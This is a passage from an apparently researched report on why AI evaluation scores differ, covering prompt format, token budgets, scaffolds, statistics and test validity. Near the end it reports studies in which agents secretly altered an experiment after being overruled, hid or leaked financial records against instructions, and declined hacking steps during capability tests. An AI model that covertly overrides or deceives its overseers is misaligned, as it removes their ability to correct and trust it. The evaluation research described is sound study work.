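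The two perplexity figures for Llama-2-7B likewise come from two formulas:

perplexity per token = e^(L / number of tokens)

perplexity per word = e^(L / number of words)

L, the model's total prediction error on the text, is the same in both formulas. The older OPT-6.7B scores 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word, while Llama scores 5.47 and 8.79. Lower is better, so Llama leads by 5.4 points per token and 3.5 per word. Someone who took OPT's per-token figure and Llama's per-word figure from different papers would calculate a lead of only 2.1 points.

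### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have run the same tests together to find where their methods differ. Just before its first meeting in November 2024, the International Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), published a pilot in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B on public benchmarks. The pilot used both Moonshot and Inspect.

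On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, Singapore first got 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. The institutes then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how the software extracted answers from replies and how long it allowed replies to be. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

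The gap was wider on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, where the British institute measured 73.3, the Singaporean 77.5 and the American 82.7. No bug explained the gap, but the American team had put more work into its prompts, so the institutes had in effect measured different things.

The pilot is encouraging because the three institutes found the cause of the GSM8K gap within about two months. However, they met every week and could see one another's code. An outsider with only the three percentages could not have found the cause. The model and the maths problems were also public, so the institutes gave up little by sharing the logs.

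A second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists six other participants. The third exercise tested agents, and its detailed report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), is mostly about method.

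Half of the third exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information, in English and eight other languages. Singapore ran the main tests in Moonshot, and the other institutes graded the results in their own languages. Some source benchmarks had used a language model to imitate tools such as email. Its output varied between runs, so the organisers wrote fixed tools by hand. Translation then introduced new differences. For example, some tools failed because a translator had changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool.

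The choice of judge model also affected the results. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, and another on 23% to 41%. A lab that switched from one judge to the other could report a different safety score for the same behaviour.

The other half tested hacking skills. The UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 problems. They used Inspect, agreed on baseline settings and then changed them one at a time. The choice of benchmark affected success far more than any setting did.

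On Intercode, one model's average score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. The second model's score barely changed with temperature, probably because its other sampling settings already limited it to the more likely tokens. A record that gives the temperature but leaves out those settings could mislead someone planning a rerun.

When the testers removed the agents' Python tool, Python itself remained installed in the container, and the agents often ran it from the command line instead. As a result, token usage on Intercode rose 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. "No Python tool" therefore describes the scaffold accurately but gives little information about what the agent could do, so a record needs to cover the container too.

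Faults in the tests caused some of the agents' failures, so a low hacking score can partly reflect a badly built test. The instructions for one Intercode problem were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file's name was "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to this mistake. Another problem required a download that worked in an ordinary browser but not in the test environment, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failed runs and 13% of the other's. A better agent might have worked around many of them, so these figures do not show how many scores were wrong.

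### Why logs are worth more than scores

A wrong file name doesn't show up in an average score, but it is obvious to anyone who reads the transcript. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the general case for reading transcripts in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. An agent may succeed because it found the answers online, or fail because a tool was missing or because it refused to try. The score does not distinguish these outcomes from ones that reflect the agent's ability.

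They tested their argument on the airline section of τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated passenger. They counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded on all five tries, so an agent with an 80% chance of success on each try would pass about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official solution contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%.

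These averages imply that the agents scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, as expected if the tasks were nearly impossible to pass. The evidence that they were faulty comes from the team's manual check of each one. The higher average without them isn't evidence of this, because the researchers began their search with tasks that agents almost always failed, and dropping those would raise the average whether or not they were faulty.

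The logs also showed differences between agents that didn't appear in the scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores, but passengers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often.

Refusals are a particular problem when evaluating dangerous capabilities. When Dubois and colleagues saw unexpectedly low hacking scores, they read some of the transcripts and found that agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or given up halfway. A search for phrases such as "sorry" missed many of these cases. The team then built a scanner, a language model instructed to sort transcripts by type of refusal. It matched human labels on 99% of a sample of 400, although the labels came from the researcher, not independent graders. An evaluator who counts refusals as failures may conclude that a model cannot hack when it only declined to. An attacker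 who finds a way past the refusals would then get a more capable model than the score suggests.

Scanners can also be used to check benchmarks for faults. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built scanners for four problems: answers that the agent can find, broken tools, unclear answer formats and tasks that an agent can pass by guessing. They tried the scanners on benchmarks from Inspect Evals and confirmed flaws in five widely used ones. Human reviewers would have struggled to find some of these flaws unaided. The scanners missed other flaws, and their accuracy varied considerably between benchmarks. Reviewers could see the scanners' verdicts when they graded the final test set, which may have inflated the agreement between reviewers and scanners.

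The team also worked out how many transcripts someone must check to be fairly confident that a benchmark is sound. Suppose that 5% of transcripts contain a flaw and that a human reviewer notices 80% of flaws. The chance of finding none in 75 transcripts is

(1 − 0.05 × 0.8)⁷⁵ ≈ 0.05

so a clean sample of that size makes a flaw rate of 5% or more unlikely. A scanner that notices only half the flaws would need about 120 transcripts. The calculation assumes that transcripts are independent. Repeated attempts at one faulty task are not, so a reviewer would do better to sample many tasks than to read many attempts at a few.

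Kirgis and colleagues list several other defects that people found by reading logs:

| Benchmark or type of test | What the logs revealed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking competitions | Agents found the flags in blog posts | Too high |
| Coding tasks | Agents looked up later versions of the code, which contained the fix | Too high |
| CORE-Bench | The grader accepted too narrow a range of answers | 17% too low for Claude Opus 4.5 |
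| HCAST, a set of software tasks | A bug in the scoring | 16% too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

People learn about such defects from scattered papers, blog posts and social media threads, so Kirgis and colleagues propose a public register of known problems for each benchmark. The register would suit the FAIR principles well, because a registry could attach a warning to every affected score. Kirgis and colleagues also want developers to release the logs behind their published scores, with redactions or restricted access where necessary.

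The main objection to log analysis is that a million-token transcript is too long for most people to read, so a language model reads it, and somebody then has to evaluate that model. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task. That is plausible for an error message or an open refusal, but less so for subtle behaviour. *Transect* (2026), which presents a method for analysing long agent runs, warns that using language models for this gives researchers a lot of freedom in how they reach their findings. A laboratory that publishes findings from a scanner should therefore record the scanner's model, prompt and definitions, as it would for any other judge.

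The International Network advises evaluators to keep the full logs of both the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, provider, commit and settings. It also advises them to label each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test. Without that label, someone who finds the files later could mistake a trial run for a final test.

### Version numbers and changes over time

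For the evaluation itself, the same guidance recommends semantic versioning, a software convention that gives each release a three-part number. In "Virology test v2.1.3", the 2 would change when the designers significantly redesign the test, the 1 when they add or adjust something, and the 3 when they fix a bug.

Users of ordinary software can usually ignore changes to the last part of a version number, which marks bug fixes. In an evaluation, a bug fix may change the score more than a redesign. Singapore's GSM8K score rose by 6.3 points after a change that would probably have been numbered as a bug fix. Test designers could flag such changes by rerunning a few reference models after every update and raising the first number whenever the scores move noticeably, however small the change to the code.

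METR, an independent group that tests AI agents, has changed its widely cited time horizon measure in this way. A model's time horizon is an estimate of how long a task can be, in the time human experts take to do it, before an agent's chance of success falls to 50%. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also changed or removed tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored, and moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect.

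METR re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier confidence intervals. This suggests that the original results were reasonably sound, although an estimate can change a lot and still fall within a wide interval. The tasks and the software changed at the same time, so we can't tell from a model's old and new estimates alone which change caused the difference.

METR also revised its estimates without running new tests, after finding a mistake in the statistical model that turns task results into time horizons. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and changed those for earlier models less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the estimates are becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as models master more of the tasks. A published time horizon therefore needs a version number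 for the analysis code as well as for the tasks. In August 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still listed 1.1 as the current version and 1.0 as the original, so readers could tell which series a figure came from. But two figures labelled 1.1 for the same model could still differ if METR calculated one before the correction and the other after it.

A company can also change the conditions of many tests at once. In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. Without access, an agent may score lower because it can't cheat by looking up the answers, or because it can't download a file or program it legitimately needs. In the joint hacking tests, the transcripts of almost all of the roughly 40 hardest Intercode problems showed failures to reach the internet. If a Claude model tested after October 2026 scores lower than an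 earlier one did, readers will need the logs to tell whether either effect was responsible.

### When a hosted model disappears

Once a developer withdraws a model that ran only on its own servers, outsiders depend on evaluation logs to learn more about it. With those logs, they can correct a faulty answer key and regrade the stored answers, leave out broken tasks, or search for refusals and cheating that nobody looked for at the time.

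Researchers can also use stored runs to find out how a model would have done with a smaller token budget. Seah and colleagues did this for models that had worked with limits of 2.5 or 5 million tokens. They counted a run as a success only if the agent had finished within a lower limit, and they tried limits from 10,000 tokens up.

Logs cannot show what a withdrawn model would have done with a larger budget, a better prompt or new questions. This is a serious loss when evaluating dangerous capabilities, because the question is usually how much a model could do with more effort. It also undermines comparisons over time. When METR adds tasks to its suite, a withdrawn model cannot attempt them, so its score stays on the old scale.

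Downloadable weights only partly solve the problem. Anyone can still run Pythia, but the hosting service used for its official score may have changed since then. *Every Eval Ever* could explain the zero only because HELM had kept lower-level files that contained the missing text.

Judge models can also become unavailable. A laboratory that loses access to its judge can no longer grade a new model the same way it graded the old ones. It can make the scores comparable again by regrading every model's answers with another judge, but only if it kept the old models' answers.

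## Comparing scores: prompts, elicitation effort and statistical error

Suppose two laboratories test the same snapshot of Model X with the same harness and the same version of the virology test. They still have to decide how to phrase the instructions, how many tokens the model may use and how many attempts it gets. These choices can change a score by more than the difference between two competing models' scores. Even if the laboratories make the same choices, their results can differ by chance.

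### Wording, format and option order

A language model continues the exact text it receives, so replacing a line break with a semicolon changes its input, although a person would hardly notice. The model may then choose a different answer, or write the same answer in a form that the grading software doesn't recognise. In multiple-choice tests, models can favour a particular letter or position, so shuffling the options changes some answers too.

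In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2023) defined a grammar of prompt formats that a reasonable person might choose. Their search procedure, FormatSpread, estimates the best and worst scores among those formats without running every one. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gap between the best and worst scores reached 76 percentage points on some tasks.

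Many tests show the model a few worked examples before the question. Su and colleagues changed only the character that separates these examples. Across 30 characters, scores on MMLU varied by 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 29 points for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?". The team could put any of the open models it compared in first place by choosing the character. These ranges describe the extremes, though. GPT-4o averaged 69% over all 30 characters, so most of them lowered its score far less than "?" did.

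Some of the variation in scores across prompts comes from how answers are graded. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in twelve templates. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90%, depending on the template, when software compared the probabilities the model assigned to each option. When a judge model read the written answers instead, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) similarly found that, in 140,000 answers from four models, whether software could parse the answer explained much of the difference between formats.

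Some of the effect of the prompt template remains even with better grading. On GPQA Diamond, human graders found that Gemma-2's answers were all right or all wrong across the twelve templates on only 52% of questions. The average score can stay steady while many individual answers change, because gains and losses cancel out.

### Measurements on newer models

Ordinary changes of format seem to matter much less for the strongest models of 2025. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared three styles of prompt on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 stayed within two points of their usual scores. Both scored about 98% to 99%, so the questions may have been too easy for the prompt to matter.

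Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found larger effects with harsher changes. They added typos, stray punctuation, irrelevant context and paraphrases to six multiple-choice benchmarks, and recorded the worst result in each group of changes:

| Model | Typos and spacing | Characters added around the prompt | Average of all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points lost | 1.9 | 2.6 |
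| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 11.5 |

Changes to quotation marks and blank lines no longer have much effect on the frontier models' scores, but GPT-5's score fell about as much as the small Llama model's when the words contained errors. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step reduced its average loss on the most damaging word-level changes only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4. Because each figure records the worst variant from a single run, chance probably makes the losses look somewhat larger than they are.

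A single change also reordered six open models in 63% of cases, where a case counts even if only two nearly tied models swap places. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews an earlier study of 20 models that also found that paraphrasing changed rankings.

Rewording a problem can still lower a strong model's accuracy substantially. On the logic puzzles in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), shuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points, but rewriting them completely lowered GPT-5's accuracy by a further 11.2 points, even though the correct answers stayed the same.

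Open models remain sensitive to option order. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) measured how consistently four of them gave the same answer after a change. Consistency was 0.91 after paraphrasing but only 0.41 after reordering the options, and it was lower still for questions about beliefs and values. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) studied models that choose repeatedly from a list, for example to navigate a website. Reordering the options gave nine out of ten models a greater than 50% chance of being on a different path by the tenth step. If the steps were independent, a 6.7% chance of switching at each one would add up to about 50% over ten steps (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5).

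Researchers disagree about whether size alone makes models less sensitive to prompt changes. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity falls as models in a series get larger, and that a single worked example reduces it substantially. Su and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama was just as sensitive to separators as the small one. Testers who can't predict how a prompt's phrasing will affect scores can run several phrasings and publish the spread.

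### Token budgets and attempts

In dangerous-capability evaluations, differences in elicitation are a bigger problem than differences in prompt punctuation. Elicitation means getting a model to show the ability it has, and too little effort can make a capable model look harmless. The result depends on the model's reasoning effort, tools, scaffold, number of attempts and total token limit, and on whether the developer's safeguards are on. A test with safeguards estimates what an ordinary user could get from the model, while a test without them comes closer to estimating what someone could do after stealing the weights or finding a way past the refusals.

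Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a security company, studied how token budgets affect agents' success on their private hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI illustrates this with a model that goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. A larger budget could therefore take a model across a safety threshold without any change to the model.

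A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would therefore cost around $3,550 per model. That is affordable for a government, but less so for a university group that wants to test twenty models.

A later article, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, reports how the token budget affects time horizons. AISI uses a stricter version of METR's measure, based on an 80% chance of success instead of 50%. For the best models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, since AISI says elsewhere that the longest task in the suite takes people 12 hours. The trend among leading models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the budget also affects how fast models appear to improve.

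Longer tasks need more tokens, so an agent on a low budget fails the tasks that would take a person longest, which are usually the ones that worry safety researchers most. One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through, and no model managed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reported that seven models released up to February 2026 improved steadily with more computation on two such networks, with no plateau. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) later found that two models levelled off on The Last Ones within 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was probably too weak to get further, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

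Outside hacking, McFadyen and colleagues found gains that varied greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
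| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the starting token budgets were already large. *More compute, more capability* instead measures the effect of going from 1 million to 10 million tokens, and reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks. By contrast, HealthBench's budget grew more than 600-fold with almost no effect. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

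Letting a model submit more answers can raise its score even where giving it more tokens doesn't. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in one run, and in half the runs told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. They counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced it. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

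Such a generous rule is more appropriate for some dangers than others. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked and can try again. Someone following a model's instructions in a biology laboratory might wait weeks to learn that a step failed, and may not be able to tell which one. The rule is therefore fairly realistic for a hacking test with instant feedback, but in a virology test it would probably exaggerate what an attacker could achieve.

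### Scaffolds

The earlier CORE-Bench Hard scores showed how much the scaffold can matter. This table adds a third scaffold for Claude Opus 4.5, and results from *CocoaBench* (2026), a set of 153 everyday computer tasks that combine coding, web search and images:

| Benchmark and model | Scores with different scaffolds |
|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code 77.8%, CORE-Agent 42.2%, HAL Generalist Agent 33.3% |
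| CocoaBench, GPT-5.4 | Codex 45.1%, OpenClaw 45.1%, Cocoa-Agent 36.6% |
| CocoaBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw 34.0%, Claude Code 25.5%, Cocoa-Agent 15.7% |

The CORE-Bench figures come from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which also lists costs on its pages *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. The best of the three scaffolds was also the cheapest, at $87 for the benchmark compared with $169 for CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 likewise cost less per CocoaBench task in Codex ($0.75) than in Cocoa-Agent ($2.31), where it did worse. Spending more money on a poor scaffold would not have revealed what these models could do.

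The leaderboard team first published a result for Claude Opus 4.5 using its own CORE-Agent. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, an outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, told the team the following week that the model did far better with Claude Code. The team checked his results over three days, corrected some grading errors and declared the benchmark solved. The *CORE-Bench Hard* page now carries a notice of this. The underestimate hurt nobody, since reproducing papers is harmless, but on a test of hacking or weapons, a regulator could have based a decision on the lower score before anyone tried a better scaffold.

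No scaffold in the table is best for every model and benchmark. Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, yet Sonnet 4.6 did better on CocoaBench with OpenClaw. The choice of scaffold also affects comparisons between models. GPT-5.4 led Sonnet 4.6 by 11 points with OpenClaw and 21 with Cocoa-Agent, though with 153 tasks, some of the difference between those leads could be due to chance.

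### One protocol for all, or the best effort for each

Testing every model with the same prompt, scaffold and budget can still favour some models, because a prompt written for one may work badly for another. Tuning the setup for each model gives a better measure of what each can do, but a tester may put more work into some models than others. Testers also differ in how much work they put into prompts, as they did in the institutes' joint reading test.

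The International Network resolves this by setting different rules for scoring outputs and generating them. Evaluators should always score every model's output with the same criteria, rubric and grader. How far they should standardise the prompts and settings depends on the purpose. They should hold a prompt constant to find out whether it works better for one model than another. If they want to know what a model is capable of, they should look for the conditions that bring out its best performance.

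For most dangerous-capability evaluations, this means tuning. A low score does little to rule out a hazard if the prompt didn't suit the model. A fixed protocol is more useful for tracking a trend, and AISI still publishes hacking horizons at 2.5 million tokens for every model. But even that trend is becoming hard to measure, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeed almost every time on the longest tasks in the suite.

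Tuning has its own trap. Suppose a tester tries ten prompts that are equally good, and chance moves each score by about three points. The best of the ten will look almost five points better than it really is. The Network therefore advises dividing the test items into three sets with no overlap:

| Set | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 items | Trying things by hand and reading the answers |
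| Tuning | Typically 70–80% of items | Choosing the prompt and settings |
| Evaluation | Typically 20–30% of items | The final score, once tuning is over |

Evaluators should not look at the evaluation set while tuning, and should record which settings they tried and discarded. Setting items aside for tuning makes the final score less precise. If the virology test has 100 items and only 25 remain for the final score, a result of 42% has a 95% interval of roughly 23% to 61%. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a large test doesn't need to use so many items for tuning. Dangerous-capability tests are often small because experts are expensive, so their designers may have to choose between a biased score and an imprecise one.

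Evaluators can often avoid choosing a single token budget by publishing a curve that shows the score at every budget up to the limit, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. Anyone with the token counts can calculate the curve from stored runs, as Seah and colleagues did for the joint hacking tests. Two laboratories with limits of 10 million and 50 million tokens could compare their models at 10 million, provided their other settings match. The curve also shows whether the limit was too low. On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their final scores are lower bounds.

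### Whether a difference could be chance

Suppose that on an easier test of 100 items, Model X gets 83 right and Model Y gets 87. The standard error of a score measures how much it would typically vary by chance. For a share p of n items, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

which gives 0.038 for Model X and 0.034 for Model Y. If all a reader has is the two scores, the standard error of the difference is

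SE of difference = √(0.038² + 0.034²) ≈ 0.050

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so Model Y could be anything from 6 points worse to 14 points better.

This calculation treats the models as if they had answered different questions. In fact they answered the same ones, and both probably struggled with the hardest. Item-level data would show how often they agreed:

| | Model Y right | Model Y wrong |
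|---|---|---|
| **Model X right** | 81 | 2 |
| **Model X wrong** | 6 | 11 |

The 92 items on which they agree contribute nothing to the difference. Model Y won 6 of the other 8 and Model X won 2. The paired standard error uses those counts:

SE of paired difference = √([(6 + 2)/100 − (0.06 − 0.02)²] / 100) = √(0.0784 / 100) = 0.028

The interval now runs from about 1.5 points worse to 9.5 points better. It is little more than half as wide as before, but it still includes zero, so it doesn't show that Model Y is better. An exact test doesn't show this either, because a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2 would occur 29% of the time if each model were equally likely to win a disputed item.

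Readers can't calculate the paired standard error from the totals alone. With scores of 83 and 87, the models might disagree on as few as 4 items or as many as 30, so the paired standard error could be anywhere from 0.020 to 0.055. Publishing the item-level data can therefore narrow the interval as much as running a much larger test. If the same pattern continued, the paired interval would exclude zero at about 190 items, and the unpaired interval at about 610.

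Item-level data can also reveal changes that don't show up in the average. When *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* added irrelevant facts to its puzzles, GPT-5-mini went from right to wrong on 14.8% of items and from wrong to right on 14.6%. Its average score barely changed, although the result changed on almost three in ten items.

### These items, or all items like them

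A score's standard error depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026; US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the items in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider class of similar items. Safety researchers normally want generalized accuracy, because no attacker will ask exactly the questions in the virology test.

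Suppose Model X has a 90% chance of success on 40 of the 100 virology items and a 10% chance on the other 60, for an average of 42%. If the tester runs the whole test ten times, the two standard errors change very differently:

| Quantity | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 3.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Generalized accuracy | 4.9 points | 4.0 points |

More runs reduce the random variation in Model X's answers, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions, because a different set of 100 might have included 50 that suited the model. Only more questions can reduce that uncertainty. The standard error formula √(p(1 − p) / n) is valid for generalized accuracy after one run, but it makes the confidence interval for benchmark accuracy too wide. Two models may differ significantly on the benchmark's items without differing significantly on the wider class of questions.

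Keller and colleagues propose estimating generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models. These models extend the item response formula from the registries section by treating item difficulties as random draws from a wider population, so they can estimate performance on items outside the test.

The team tried this with 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the reasoning collection BIG-Bench Hard, and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. The method also estimates how hard each item is. On GPQA Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the items were for the models.

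The narrower intervals require extra assumptions. In safety work, the assumption that the questions are a random sample of the relevant knowledge needs particular care. If virologists wrote 100 questions about the topics they knew best, those questions aren't a random sample of what an attacker needs to know. A mixed model will still produce an interval for "questions like these", but someone has to argue separately that they represent what an attacker needs to know.

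### How consistent an agent is

Mixed models can also separate differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. In a BIG-Bench Hard example from NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, AI models averaged roughly 83% on both a table-reading task and a task about spotting logical fallacies, but they answered each table question more consistently.

For agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures in four groups. Consistency covers repeated runs under the same conditions, robustness covers rephrased instructions and broken tools, predictability covers whether the agent knows when it is likely to fail, and safety covers how often it breaks rules and how badly. They calculate outcome consistency as the average over tasks of

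(2p − 1)²

where p is the agent's success rate on a task. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

A score from one run can't show how consistent an agent is. For example, two agents might both average 70%. Agent A always solves the same seven tasks in ten and always fails the rest, so its consistency is 1. Agent B has a 70% chance on every task, so its consistency is 0.16. A company that needs five successes in a row would get them on 70% of tasks from Agent A, but only 17% from Agent B. An attacker who needs one success in five tries would do better with Agent B, which would solve 99.8% of tasks, while Agent A would still solve 70%. At the same average score, an inconsistent agent is therefore less useful for work that must succeed every time, but more dangerous when an attacker can fail without serious consequences.

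Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months on τ-bench's customer-service tasks and on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks. They ran every task five times, rephrased the instructions five ways and made tools fail at random. Accuracy rose a good deal across those releases, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents handled tool failures well, but sensitivity to rephrasing varied substantially between models, with modest improvements in the newest.

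They found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The formula may partly explain this, since a weak model that fails every time gets a perfect consistency score. They also left safety out of the overall average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time but causes a disaster the other 1% would still get a good average.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the same group of researchers, urges NIST to warn evaluators against treating a single run as proof of reliable ability. It recommends publishing how much results vary between runs and between prompt phrasings. A registry would need to store every run separately to support this, because Agents A and B would look identical in a file that kept only averages.

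### When two tests share a label

Two scores aren't comparable if the tests measure different things, even with the same settings, enough items and repeated runs. One "virology" test may measure recall of textbook facts, while another may measure whether the model can find the mistake in a failed experiment. A model could do well on the first and badly on the second.

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they can't observe intelligence or personality directly. They call such a quantity a construct, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies several of their checks to AI benchmarks. The test should look reasonable, and its items should cover all the important parts of the ability. Its results should correlate only with those of tests of similar abilities.

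*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) builds a statistical model from the correlations. If two tests both measure practical virology, language models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. If both tests correlate just as strongly with a mathematics test, they may be measuring general ability rather than virology in particular.

What a test measures can also change as models improve. Romanou and colleagues found that changes to the prompt accounted for more than half the variation in results on MMLU and GPQA, a larger share than differences between items. They suggest that many models now know the material about equally well, so the scores increasingly reflect how well a model copes with messy text. Comparisons made in 2023 and 2026 could therefore use identical items and settings and still rank models on different abilities.

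Checking whether test scores correlate requires results from many models on several tests of the same hazard. Public registries have plenty of comparable results for mathematics but few for dangerous capabilities. For now, an outsider who wants to know whether two virology tests measure the same ability has to read the questions, which is difficult when laboratories have good reasons to keep them secret.

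## Alignment evaluations: scenarios, judges and models that recognise a test

Anyone with an answer key can check a model's answer to a virology question, but alignment evaluations rarely have a key because nobody can write one for most behaviour. Reasonable people can disagree about the answer to the grader's question, which Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) sums up as "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?"

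OpenAI (2025) tested whether models follow a developer's instructions when a user pushes against them. In one conversation, the developer had told the model to speak only in poems, and the user then described a friend's apparent allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave plain advice. The scoring rule counted this as a failure, although OpenAI thought the models had done the right thing.

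*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a fictional startup founder asks an AI agent on his laptop to send investors a payout figure that leaves out $35,000 he paid himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notices and later removed the payment from the records. In another, it leaked the evidence to a lawyer and warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues treat both runs as failures, but a tester who thinks agents should report fraud would count the warning as correct behaviour.

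Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document on how their models should behave. Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini, so when a Gemini model secretly altered an experiment, Lynch and colleagues used Anthropic's document for Claude as their reference point.

### How definitions and scenarios change a ranking

The altered experiment comes from a scenario in which the model works as a research agent at an AI company. The agent has objected to an experiment on welfare grounds, and the project lead has overruled it. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times on each of twelve models. They separated secret changes to the experiment from changes that the agent had no permission to make but told the team about. Four of the models did as follows:

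| Model | Secret changes | Disclosed changes | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Kimi did worse than Opus 4.6 when only secret changes are counted, but better when all unauthorised changes are. Chance could explain either gap, since a model that made no secret changes in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs are too few to rank models.

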